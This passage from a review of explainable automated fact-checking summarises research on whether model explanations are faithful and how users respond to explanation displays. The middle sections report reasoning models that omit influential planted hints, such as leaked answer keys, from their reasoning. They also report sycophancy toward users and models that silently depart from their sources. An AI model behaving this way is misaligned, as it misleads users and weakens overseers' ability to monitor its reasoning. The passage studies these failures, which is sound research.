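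Generated reasons can contain mistakes that extraction would not produce. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) gives examples of faulty justifications that led a fact-checking model to wrong verdicts. One claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but contained no dates. The generated explanation gave September 26 as the correct date, and the model marked the claim as refuted. A reader could not tell from the explanation's fluent, specific wording that nothing in the evidence supported that date.

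### CLUE: explaining why the model is uncertain

Most written explanations argue for the verdict, even when the evidence is mixed. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains the model's uncertainty instead. CLUE takes a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and works in three stages.

First, it measures the uncertainty. The model assigns a probability P to each of three verdicts (supported, refuted or neutral), and CLUE computes their entropy:

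u = −Σ P ln P

If the probabilities are 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, u is 0.27. If they are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, u is 0.80. The maximum is 1.10, when all three verdicts are equally likely. The score measures how uncertain the model is without identifying the cause of the uncertainty.

Second, CLUE looks for pairs of phrases that may be responsible. It picks the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most for the answer and uses that head's weights to find strongly connected words, both between the claim and the evidence and between the pieces of evidence. A grouping algorithm joins these words into phrases, and another language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

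Third, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt that instructs the original model to give its verdict and then describe how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. For the 5G claim, one document might state that viruses cannot travel on radio waves, and another that outbreaks and 5G masts overlap on a map. The explanation would name this conflict as a reason for the lower certainty. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards the selected phrases while it writes.

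To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. They recorded how much each one changed the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and whether the explanation mentioned it. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the words that changed the uncertainty more. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was negative for all three models on both datasets (−0.03 to −0.13), so the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. With CLUE, the correlation was higher but still weak, between 0.005 and 0.102.

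CLUE's explanations also left out many of the phrase pairs they were supposed to describe. The most complete ones mentioned, on average, 44% of the pairs in the prompt. GPT-4o assigns the labels "agree" and "disagree" from the text, so they don't come from the model whose uncertainty CLUE explains. The method also covers only uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence, but a model can be uncertain because evidence is missing.

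Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These figures appear to combine the two versions, and one of the two CLUE explanations would come first 67% of the time by chance, so the preference for CLUE in first-place rankings is smaller than it looks. Raters slightly preferred the version without attention steering, although the steered version was more faithful.

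### Why fluent reasons may not be the model's reasons

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this process has no access to information about how the model made its prediction, so the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. If the verdict "false" is already in the text, the model continues with reasons that suit it, and it could have done the same for "true".

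When a model is asked to give its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can affect the verdict, but the model may still settle on an answer early and write a justification that makes no difference. It may also respond to something it leaves out of the reasons, such as the user's opinion. Models tend to agree with users, which is known as sycophancy, so someone who asks "Isn't it obvious that 5G spreads COVID-19?" may get a different answer from someone who asks neutrally, and the model can cite evidence in both cases.

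A model's real process is usually unknown, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out, so researchers cannot compare the written reasons with it directly. Instead, they change the input or the reasoning and look for inconsistencies. Such a test can expose an unfaithful explanation, but passing it does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

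### Early tests

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) searched for words or short phrases that changed a model's answer when inserted, then checked whether the explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model had to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument. It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

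They tested four versions of a small language model on three datasets. For the version with the most failures on each dataset, they found an unmentioned word of this kind in 37%, 52% and 59% of test cases. The test covers only one kind of failure and depends on how well the search works, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. Whether the model gave its reasons before or after the answer made little difference, though explanations written first were slightly less faithful in most comparisons.

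Later tests used larger models and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before answering. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If that answer matches the one given after the full reasoning, the remaining steps probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

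Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In a problem that required calculating 24% of 30%, they changed 24% to 20%, and the model continued from the wrong figure to a wrong answer, so it was using the text. This test ranked the eight tasks by the model's reliance on its reasoning in nearly the same order as the first test did. The reasoning mattered most on problems that the model was bad at without it. An AI fact-checker's written steps may likewise matter least for claims that it can judge accurately without them.

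The same study found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objected that a model's preference for certain answer choices affects the measure. A less capable model that nearly always picks "A" will pick it with or without the reasoning, and the measure counts this as unfaithful. After the researchers corrected for this preference, the less capable models' unfaithfulness scores dropped from high to low.

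### Tests on current reasoning models

Companies now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. But they still leave out many of these cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

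Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is [target]". A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used two methods to decide whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the trace. In the other, a keyword search came first, and a panel of three models judged the unclear cases.

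| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

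The sixth hint, which reordered the answer choices, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The other method gave 82.6%. The number of parameters a model used for each token was almost unrelated to the result.

The two methods differ most on the professor hint, probably because they measure different things. The search counted any trace containing a keyword such as "professor", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace could pass the search by mentioning the professor and still present the answer as a matter of chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic study, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. These percentages depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how acknowledgement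 is defined, so they do not describe a fixed property of a model.

Lay users often read only the visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and answers separately for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
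| Trace does not mention the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained a keyword and none of the answers did. Keyword matching misses paraphrases and counts common words such as "source" and "pattern". Traces are also much longer than answers, so they have more chances to contain a match. Still, someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

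*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in a setting closer to fact-checking than multiple-choice exams are. Cues about what the user preferred appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a tool, such as a search. The cues were acknowledged less often in the reasoning when they came from a tool or were only implied. An AI fact-checker gets its documents from tools, so a slanted phrase in a retrieved page might affect the verdict without appearing in the reasons.

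Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", giving a supporting argument each time. At least one of those arguments must leave out what actually led to the answer, such as a tendency to say yes.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They did for every model tested, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the observer's wrong predictions. The observers were other language models, so lay users may benefit less. Still, the result suggests that written reasons contain some information about what a model does, although a reader has no easy way to tell which parts are informative.

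### If the reader can check the source

One reply is that even an unfaithful reason can help someone judge a claim if it cites a source they can check. Similarly, people can check a doctor's argument without knowing how the doctor thought of it.

This seems right, but it requires the reader to open the source and understand it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* also describes a claim that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. The evidence stated that it had never been on the Security Council's agenda. The generated explanation treated "never listed" as "removed", and the model supported the claim. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the claim with the evidence, but not just by seeing that there was a citation.

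Models may also change what a source states. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that overrode a source's content when they had to stay faithful to it. In 65.1% of one Claude Sonnet model's reasoning traces on opposing sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it in the output. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so in the trace. A fact-checking system has to describe misleading documents accurately to refute them, so a "corrected" summary would misinform the reader about what those documents claim.

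Readers cannot tell from an accurate citation how the system chose it. Suppose the search returns six studies of a new drug, two favourable and four unfavourable, and the user evidently hopes the drug works. If that hope influences the model's answer, it could cite only the two favourable studies. The citations would be correct, but the reader would get a distorted picture and would have to know what else the system found to notice.

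A true reason for one verdict also does not help readers predict the next verdict, and it does not explain the certainty score. The WHO page would be the same whether the system was 94% or 60% certain.

### What professional fact-checkers asked for

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. Each described a claim they had recently checked, the tools they used and what they would want an automated system to explain.

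Fact-checkers try to publish enough detail for readers to repeat the check, down to the database and the page number, and some avoid paid tools because readers could not use them. They also wanted to be able to follow an AI system's steps: what it searched for, which sources it looked at and why it selected some of them. Technical detail did not meet this need. One journalist had used a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a year of someone's tweets and narrowed them down by certain keywords.

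They also wanted specific evidence, such as the passage that supports a verdict or the second in a video when a speaker's lips move wrongly. They preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks.

Certainty scores alone did not satisfy the fact-checkers. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for it, such as a key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. CLUE partly meets this request, since it can identify conflicts between documents but does not assess their authors' records. The fact-checkers also wanted to know what evidence was missing so that they could ask an expert for it.

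Only three of the ten fact-checkers raised faithfulness as a separate theme. Some wanted an explanation they could pass on to readers, even if it did not describe how the tool worked. One worried that the system might be inventing its own method. Fact-checkers' published explanations are also incomplete records. Several struggled to say how they had reached a verdict, and one described research as chaotic and the article as a logical path laid through it afterwards. But colleagues and editors check the human explanations before publication.

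Some of the fact-checkers' requests seem likely to carry over to lay users, though the interviews do not show what lay users need. Lay readers need a specific passage more than professionals do, because a professional could find the document without help. Reasons for uncertainty should also be useful to both groups, especially as people tend to find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Fact-checkers need a full search record to defend a published verdict, but someone scrolling through posts has little time to repeat a search and less training in judging sources. A short note that the system found no primary source, or that most of the studies it found disagree, might give that reader much of the same benefit, but experiments would have to test this.

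### Influence scores for sources instead of words

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also uses numerical scores but gives them to sources. It argues that lay users can understand a score for a news article more easily than one for a token. The system is for AI agents that call several tools, such as databases and search services, before answering. It shows a short rationale and a ranked list of the sources, each with a score from 0 to 1.

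A separate program computes the scores, so they do not depend on the model's account of itself. It turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are. The default score is:

score = 0.40 × similarity to the final answer + 0.30 × average similarity to the reasoning steps + 0.20 × share of reasoning steps that are similar enough + 0.10 × directness

Directness is higher when fewer reasoning steps are linked to the source. If no steps are linked to it, the program uses only similarity and directness, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20. In one demonstration, an agent gave career advice to an invented mathematics student. The student's social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 and a directness of 1, so its score was 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.74, the highest of five sources. When the researchers reran the agent without the profile, the recommendation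 changed from policy analyst to data scientist.

Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores measure similarity, not cause. The scores do not add up to 100%, and they are unsigned, so they do not show whether a page supports or contradicts the answer. An answer that refutes the 5G theory may closely resemble a page that promotes it. That page could get a high score, and a reader of the fact-check might mistake it for the main evidence behind the verdict.

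Removing a source and running the system again tests that source's influence more directly. In three demonstrations with invented data, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. In the career advice demonstration, the new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 without the top-ranked source and 0.91 without the bottom-ranked one. Users can run this test themselves, although a new answer may also differ somewhat by chance.

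Of 50 people who tried the system, 46 gave a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Half the participants worked in AI development and half studied computing, so none were lay users. The study had no comparison group without the scores, and the question combined understanding with trust, so the result does not show that anyone became better at recognising a bad recommendation.

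## Five explanation displays for the same fact-checker

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) compared five kinds of explanation with a bare verdict. They recruited 180 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and put 30 in each of six groups. Five groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and the sixth saw the same verdict without one, so that the experiment could measure what an explanation adds.

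Everyone rated the same 12 political headlines, six true and six false, which came from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each headline appeared as a Facebook-style post with a verdict from an automated fact-checker. One true headline reported that Josh Hawley was the only senator to vote against a bill on COVID hate crimes. One false headline claimed that Nikki Haley, a former UN ambassador, had changed her name to sound less foreign. One group saw only the verdict, and each of the others also saw one of these displays, with a short guide to reading it:

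| Display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| LIME | Words of the headline with their contributions towards "true" or "fake", and a probability for each verdict |
| SHAP | A bar of arrows pushing towards one verdict or the other |
| Attention | Words of the headline in deeper or lighter shades of one colour, and a prediction score |
| Comments | Three real comments from Twitter or Reddit, coloured by whether they supported the headline |
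| Evidence | Three excerpts from real news articles, in the same layout as the comments |

Lim and Perrault drew mock-ups of the displays, with no working fact-checker behind them, so they could give the three word-importance displays the same numbers. If the LIME display gave a probability of 0.26 for "fake", red arrows filled 26% of the SHAP bar and the attention display had a score of 0.26. Real LIME, SHAP and attention scores usually differ from one another, so the experiment compares three ways of drawing word scores rather than computing them.

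### Agreement with the verdict

Participants rated each headline from 1 (false) to 4 (true), with no neutral option. Lim and Perrault converted the ratings into agreement scores. Someone who rated a true headline "true" or a false headline "false" got 4, and someone who chose the opposite end of the scale got 1.

The average score was 3.24 with the bare verdict, 3.49 with SHAP, 3.31 with news evidence and 3.21 with attention. SHAP was the only display that raised agreement significantly above the bare verdict. Over 12 headlines, its advantage of 0.25 adds up to three steps on the scale per person, equivalent to moving from "somewhat true" to "true" on three true headlines.

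The type of display accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.027, p = 0.012), and that p-value may be too low. The usual formula for this effect size is (H − k + 1)/(n − k), where H is the test statistic (14.58), k is the number of groups (6) and n is the number of scores. The result is 0.027 if n is 360 (two scores per person) but 0.055 if n is 180 (one per person). The test therefore seems to have used two scores per person, probably one for true headlines and one for false ones, although it assumes that all scores are independent. If people who agreed more on true headlines also tended to agree more on false ones, the true p-value would be higher and the evidence for a difference weaker.

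The meaning of the higher score is also unclear. Lim and Perrault call it agreement with the fact-checker, but they calculated it from whether each headline was true. The two are the same only if every verdict was correct, which the paper does not state outright, though its scoring depends on it. A participant who ignored the headlines and explanations and copied all 12 verdicts would then have got a perfect 4. The SHAP bars may have helped people judge the headlines, or they may only have made people more willing to copy the verdicts. The experiment could not detect such overreliance, because that would have required some wrong verdicts.

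Every group also saw a verdict, so the results show only what the explanations added to it, not how much the verdict itself helped.

### What the displays can and cannot be compared on

The three word-importance displays used the same numbers, so Lim and Perrault could attribute differences between them to the design. They suggest that SHAP and LIME were more convincing than attention because the first two showed the direction of each word's effect, while attention had only a single shade. This fits the finding that people use signed bars more accurately than unsigned ones. But LIME also showed direction and did not raise agreement significantly compared with showing only the verdict, so direction alone may not explain SHAP's result. With 30 people per group, chance could account for some of the gap between SHAP and LIME.

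The comparison between SHAP and news evidence is harder to interpret. The difference between 3.49 and 3.31 was statistically significant, but Lim and Perrault warn against reading much into it because the displays differed in both format and information. The SHAP group saw a graphic about the headline's words, while the evidence group read sentences from other articles, so the format, the information or both could have caused the difference. Separating these effects would take at least two more groups, such as one that read the word scores as sentences and one that saw the evidence as a chart.

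Comments and news evidence had the same layout, so format is less of a problem when comparing them. However, Lim and Perrault used real material and could not find comments and articles that made parallel points. If the comments on a headline were clearer or more relevant than the articles, the comments display would do better for reasons unrelated to the text's source.

### News evidence and false headlines

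People who saw news excerpts below the headline as evidence agreed with the verdict more on true headlines than on false ones. Every other group, including the one that saw only the verdict, did the opposite. Compared with the verdict-only group, people who saw news evidence agreed more on true headlines and less on false ones, so they were less inclined to call a false headline false.

Lim and Perrault found this surprising and wondered whether the excerpts had failed to convince people or had even convinced them of the opposite. They mention falling trust in the news media as a possible cause. But people who distrusted the excerpts would presumably have ignored them on true headlines too, and agreement went up on those headlines.

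The layout is another possible explanation. The top box always contained an excerpt that supported the headline or was neutral towards it, even if the headline was false. Someone checking the claim about Nikki Haley's name would therefore have seen the word "false" followed by an excerpt that did not contradict the claim. Anyone who read only the top box would have had a reason to doubt a correct verdict.

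But the comments display followed the same rule, and agreement was higher with it than with the bare verdict on both true and false headlines. The order of the boxes can't be the whole explanation, unless people take a supportive news article more seriously than a supportive comment from a stranger. Lim and Perrault did not vary the order, so the question is open. The result is still a warning that a system showing documents from both sides has to make clear which ones its verdict is based on.

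### More uniform ratings

Agreement scores also varied less from person to person with SHAP and LIME. The standard deviation fell from 0.57 with the bare verdict to 0.44 with SHAP and 0.39 with LIME, and both reductions were significant. Lim and Perrault conclude that people relied on the explanations and that these displays can help users decide more confidently whether news is true, which they call a clear benefit.

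SHAP's lower spread shows only that people's agreement scores were more uniform. Suppose that four people have scores of 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and four others have scores of 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. Both groups average 3.25, so the second group is more uniform but no better at judging headlines. Uniform scores also don't establish confidence, which the experiment did not measure. Part of SHAP's lower spread could come from its higher average, because scores close to the maximum of 4 have less room to vary.

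Similar ratings are good only if they are correct. An explanation that draws everyone towards the fact-checker's verdict would also narrow the spread of ratings when the verdict is wrong, so more people would make the same mistake.

### No detectable effect on sharing

Participants also rated how willing they were to share each headline, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The averages were 2.28 with the bare verdict, 2.08 with LIME, 2.04 with SHAP, 2.13 with comments, 2.29 with attention, and 2.29 with evidence. The differences were not significant (p = 0.36).

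Lim and Perrault also found that the displays had no significant effect on discernment in sharing (p = 0.25). They cite earlier research in which social motives influenced sharing more than accuracy did.

The null result does not rule out a modest effect. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 in each group of 30 people, so a difference of less than about half a point would usually go undetected. The result also concerns only what an explanation adds to a verdict, and the verdict itself may have affected sharing.

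### Divided comments

After the task, participants wrote what they thought of the display they had seen. Of 133 usable answers, 69 were positive, 36 negative, 21 mixed and seven conditional. People often praised the fact-checker as useful (46 positive remarks, nine negative) but were much more critical of its trustworthiness (seven positive, 23 negative). Some distrusted algorithms, and others suspected fact-checkers of serving a political side.

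People sometimes had opposite opinions of the same display. One person called the LIME display "very cluttered", while another found it simple and easy to use. One thought the content of the comments display was "trustworthy and compelling", while another called a fact-check based on comments "completely biased and unreliable". Each person saw only one display, so these remarks don't compare one display with another. Lim and Perrault conclude that no single explanation suits everyone.

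Lim and Perrault had found a clearer preference in a small earlier study, *Explanation Preferences in XAI Fact-Checkers* (2022). Its 22 participants preferred explanations that resembled ordinary fact-checking, used text or contained more detail. SHAP bars do not resemble ordinary fact-checking, yet agreement in the larger experiment was highest with them. The explanations people prefer may therefore differ from those that make them agree.

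Two participants worried that people would learn how the system weighted words and then write posts to evade it, like the advertiser who adds "study" to a false headline to lower its score. Lim and Perrault therefore suggested that word-importance displays might be best kept for engineers and professional fact-checkers, with the public getting evidence or written explanations instead. Their agreement scores favour the opposite choice, but are weak evidence for either.

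### Earlier experiments on explainable news checking

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) had already tested a fact-checker that made mistakes, in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*. Their 201 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, worked through a queue of news stories, half of them false, each with a list of related articles. They had to share 12 stories they believed to be true, and could report a story as fake or skip it.

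One group worked without AI. A second could click to see a verdict and the system's confidence in it. Three more groups also got explanations:

- a heat map of attention weights over the words of the headline and the related articles;
- charts of how much each related article and its source had contributed, with the three most important sentences from each article;
- both of these together.

The system combined four real models, and the researchers arranged the stories so that one verdict in every four was wrong. Participants did not know this and never learned whether a verdict was correct.

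Without AI, 68.4% of the stories that people shared were true. With the verdict and all the explanations, 75.05% were true, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). The explanations did not significantly improve on the verdict alone, so the verdict may account for most of the increase.

For the last four stories, participants predicted the AI's verdict before seeing it. They were right 62.2% of the time with all the explanations and 54.65% with the heat map alone, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the explanations made people's predictions significantly more accurate than showing the verdict without an explanation did. One participant said they had felt sure they understood the system, but then got only one of the four predictions right by their own count.

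The heat map also made people rely on the system much less. Those who saw it agreed with 51% of the verdicts, compared with about 70% in the other groups that had AI. On average, they estimated the system's accuracy at 45.55%, although it was 75%. In their written answers, 63.5% mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict. They seem to have understood the display well enough but thought keywords were a poor basis for judging news.

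Mohseni and colleagues interpret the drop as a success, because the explanations helped people avoid overtrusting a system whose reasoning did not make sense to them. Some distrust was reasonable, but agreement fell much further than the error rate could justify. If people judged 100 stories with the usual mix of verdicts, 25 verdicts would be wrong. Agreeing with 51 means rejecting 49, so at least 24 of the rejected verdicts would be correct. The exact number depends on which stories people skipped. The researchers reported only one agreement rate for correct and wrong verdicts combined, so it is unclear whether the heat map reduced overreliance.

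In *How Level of Explanation Detail Affects Human Performance in Interpretable Intelligent Systems*, Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) instead varied the amount of detail in the explanations. Participants used an AI system to assess news statements and learned to predict its output. More detailed explanations improved their understanding of the AI but took more time and attention, which matters for fact-checks on social media, where people may spend only a few seconds on a post. Lim and Perrault also found that reading explanations tired people out, so they halved their set of headlines from 24 to 12.

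### SHAP highlights on wrong verdicts

*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, did separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. It asked 70 people to judge 25 short news items. They first decided for themselves whether an item was true or fake, then saw the AI's output and decided again. Recording the first answer makes it possible to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

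The verdicts came from a real classifier, and Yao chose items so that it was wrong on 10 of the 25. For example, it marked a true item about blue-ringed octopus venom as fake. At first 67.1% of participants judged this item correctly, but only 44.3% did in their final answers.

Each person saw five items without any AI advice and five with each of four displays. The first display showed only the verdict and its score. The second added SHAP highlights, which coloured the words that pushed the verdict towards "fake" or "true". In the third, participants clicked to reveal the highlights three at a time, strongest first. The fourth was like the third but added a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

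| Display | Final answer matched a wrong verdict | Switched to a wrong verdict | Final answer matched a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score | 85 of 140 (60.7%) | 45 | 192 of 210 (91.4%) |
| All SHAP highlights at once | 86 of 140 (61.4%) | 46 | 191 of 210 (91.0%) |
| Highlights three at a time | 82 of 140 (58.6%) | 31 | 198 of 210 (94.3%) |
| Three at a time, with warning | 73 of 140 (52.1%) | 38 | 184 of 210 (87.6%) |

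Compared with the bare verdict, showing all the SHAP highlights at once did not help people notice that the AI was wrong, or make them noticeably more likely to follow it. Of the 86 final answers that matched a wrong verdict, 40 had matched it from the beginning. The other 46 were switches from the right answer, out of 100 cases in which the person had started with it. With the bare verdict, there were 45 such switches.

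Revealing the highlights in steps looks better than showing them all at once, with 31 switches instead of 46. Part of that gap exists because more people in the stepwise condition had agreed with the wrong verdict before they saw it, so fewer could switch. Among those who started with the right answer, about 35% switched, compared with 46% when all the highlights appeared at once. Clicking through the steps also kept people on the screen longer (a median of 7.8 seconds instead of 4.0), so extra time to think could have had the same effect without any highlights.

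With the warning, people's final answers matched the AI's wrong verdicts less often, but also matched its correct verdicts less often. The warning may have made people more sceptical of the AI in general without helping them tell which verdicts to doubt.

All these comparisons are exploratory. None of the planned comparisons between displays was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimated odds ratio for ending up with a wrong verdict with static highlights, compared with the bare verdict, was 1.04 (interval 0.72 to 1.50), so the highlights could have lowered or raised those odds by a fair amount without the study detecting it. Yao recruited participants through personal networks, student communities and online forums. Each participant saw an average of only two wrong verdicts per display.

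The study also did not check whether participants noticed or understood the highlights. Participants spent a median of 2.6 seconds on the screen with the bare verdict and 4.0 seconds with the static highlights, which left little time to work out what the colours on individual words meant. Many may have read only the verdict.

The AI's high error rate is also not representative of ordinary use. The AI was right on 60% of the items, while participants were right about 74% of the time on their own, so following it more would tend to make them less accurate. With static highlights, participants' accuracy fell from 75.4% before the advice to 70.0% after it, but their confidence in their answers rose by about eight points on a 100-point scale, compared with five points when they saw only the verdict.

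## Highlighted words and written reasons tested on crowdworkers and journalists

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared written reasons with highlighted words among journalists and lay users. Neither Lim and Perrault nor Yao tested a written explanation. Of the 600 participants in the 2024 study, 167 failed the test questions. The other 433 were 406 crowdworkers from Crowdee, a website for small paid tasks, and 27 journalists from media outlets that work with the research institute.

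### Three versions of a simulated fact-checker

Each participant used one version of the system:

- The verdict-only version showed a news article, its source and date, and the AI's rating of how true it was, from 0 to 100%.
- The highlights version added yellow marks on statements that bore on the article's truthfulness, blue-green marks on emotional language, and a readability score (easy, medium or hard).
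- The written version added a short text to the verdict-only display, giving reasons why the article was true or false.

The researchers marked the highlights by hand and took the reasons from human sources such as the summaries on Snopes, so no AI model produced either. The highlights therefore show what a person considered relevant, not what moved a model's score, as word-importance explanations from LIME or SHAP do. The researchers describe the written reasons as an idealised version of what a future system might offer. They show what good reasons could do for readers without the errors that language models introduce, such as the invented date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation.

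The eight articles came from Snopes and PolitiFact and dealt with the environment, crime and gender. The AI rated six of them correctly, two clear-cut and four partly misleading. Its ratings for the other two were wrong by design, marking a true article as fake and a fake one as true. Both articles were clear-cut, which made the mistakes easier to spot. Participants rated each article before and after seeing the AI's rating.

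### Accuracy before and after the AI's rating

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AI | 0.75 | |

The crowdworkers' improvement was statistically significant, but the journalists' was not (p = 0.72). A gain of 0.09 over eight articles is about 0.7 of an article per person.

The 0.82 figure combines all three versions, including the one without explanations. It reflects the AI's rating and a second look at the article, as well as any effect of the explanations. No group rated the articles twice without the AI, so the effect of the second look is unknown.

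Crowdworkers with the AI were also significantly more accurate than the AI alone. This result depends on the design, because the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 0.75 and made its mistakes easy to notice. Someone who accepted the six correct ratings and spotted one of the two wrong ones would score 0.875. The journalists had less to gain, since they were more accurate than the AI before they saw its ratings.

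### Did written reasons bring crowdworkers level with journalists?

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers with written reasons performed about as well as journalists. They compared the two groups' accuracy separately for each version:

| Version | p-value for the gap | Chance that a journalist outscored a crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.06 | 71% |
| Highlights | 0.02 | 71% |
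| Written reasons | 0.32 | 59% |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the published test statistics, of the chance that a randomly chosen journalist scored higher than a randomly chosen crowdworker. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no gap. The estimate depends on how many journalists used each version, which the paper reports as 8, 9 and 10 in the text but 10, 7 and 10 in a table. The percentages assume 7, 10 and 10, which fit the published p-values best. With the numbers in the text, the percentages would be 74%, 67% and 59%.

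A p-value of 0.32 means that the test did not detect a gap, which doesn't show that there was none. If it did, crowdworkers who saw only the verdict would also have equalled the journalists, because 0.06 is not significant either. With ten journalists, the 59% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. To show that the groups performed equally well, the researchers would have had to decide how small a gap counts as negligible and then rule out a larger one.

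The gap seems to have been smaller with written reasons, but different journalists used each version. The ten who saw written reasons may have been less skilled than the others, or the difference may be due to chance. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) had the same problem when it compared lay raters with four journalists, since one or two unusual journalists could have shifted the benchmark. Larger expert samples are possible, as *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* had 103 professional journalists assess machine-generated explanations, but it studied the quality of the explanations, not how journalists compare with lay users.

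A better test of written reasons would leave the journalists out and compare crowdworkers who saw written reasons with those who saw only the verdict. Each group had more than 130 people, but Schmitt and colleagues report no significance test of the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### Understanding, usefulness and trust

After each article, participants rated the system on seven-point scales. The table shows how each explanation compared with the verdict alone:

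| Rating | Highlights | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' understanding | Higher | Higher |
| Crowdworkers' usefulness | Higher | Higher |
| Crowdworkers' trust | Higher | Higher |
| Journalists' understanding | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Journalists' usefulness | Higher | Higher |
| Journalists' trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

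In a longer questionnaire at the end, both explanations also significantly raised the journalists' ratings of understanding and trust. Trust ratings were slightly higher with written reasons than with highlights, but the difference was not significant.

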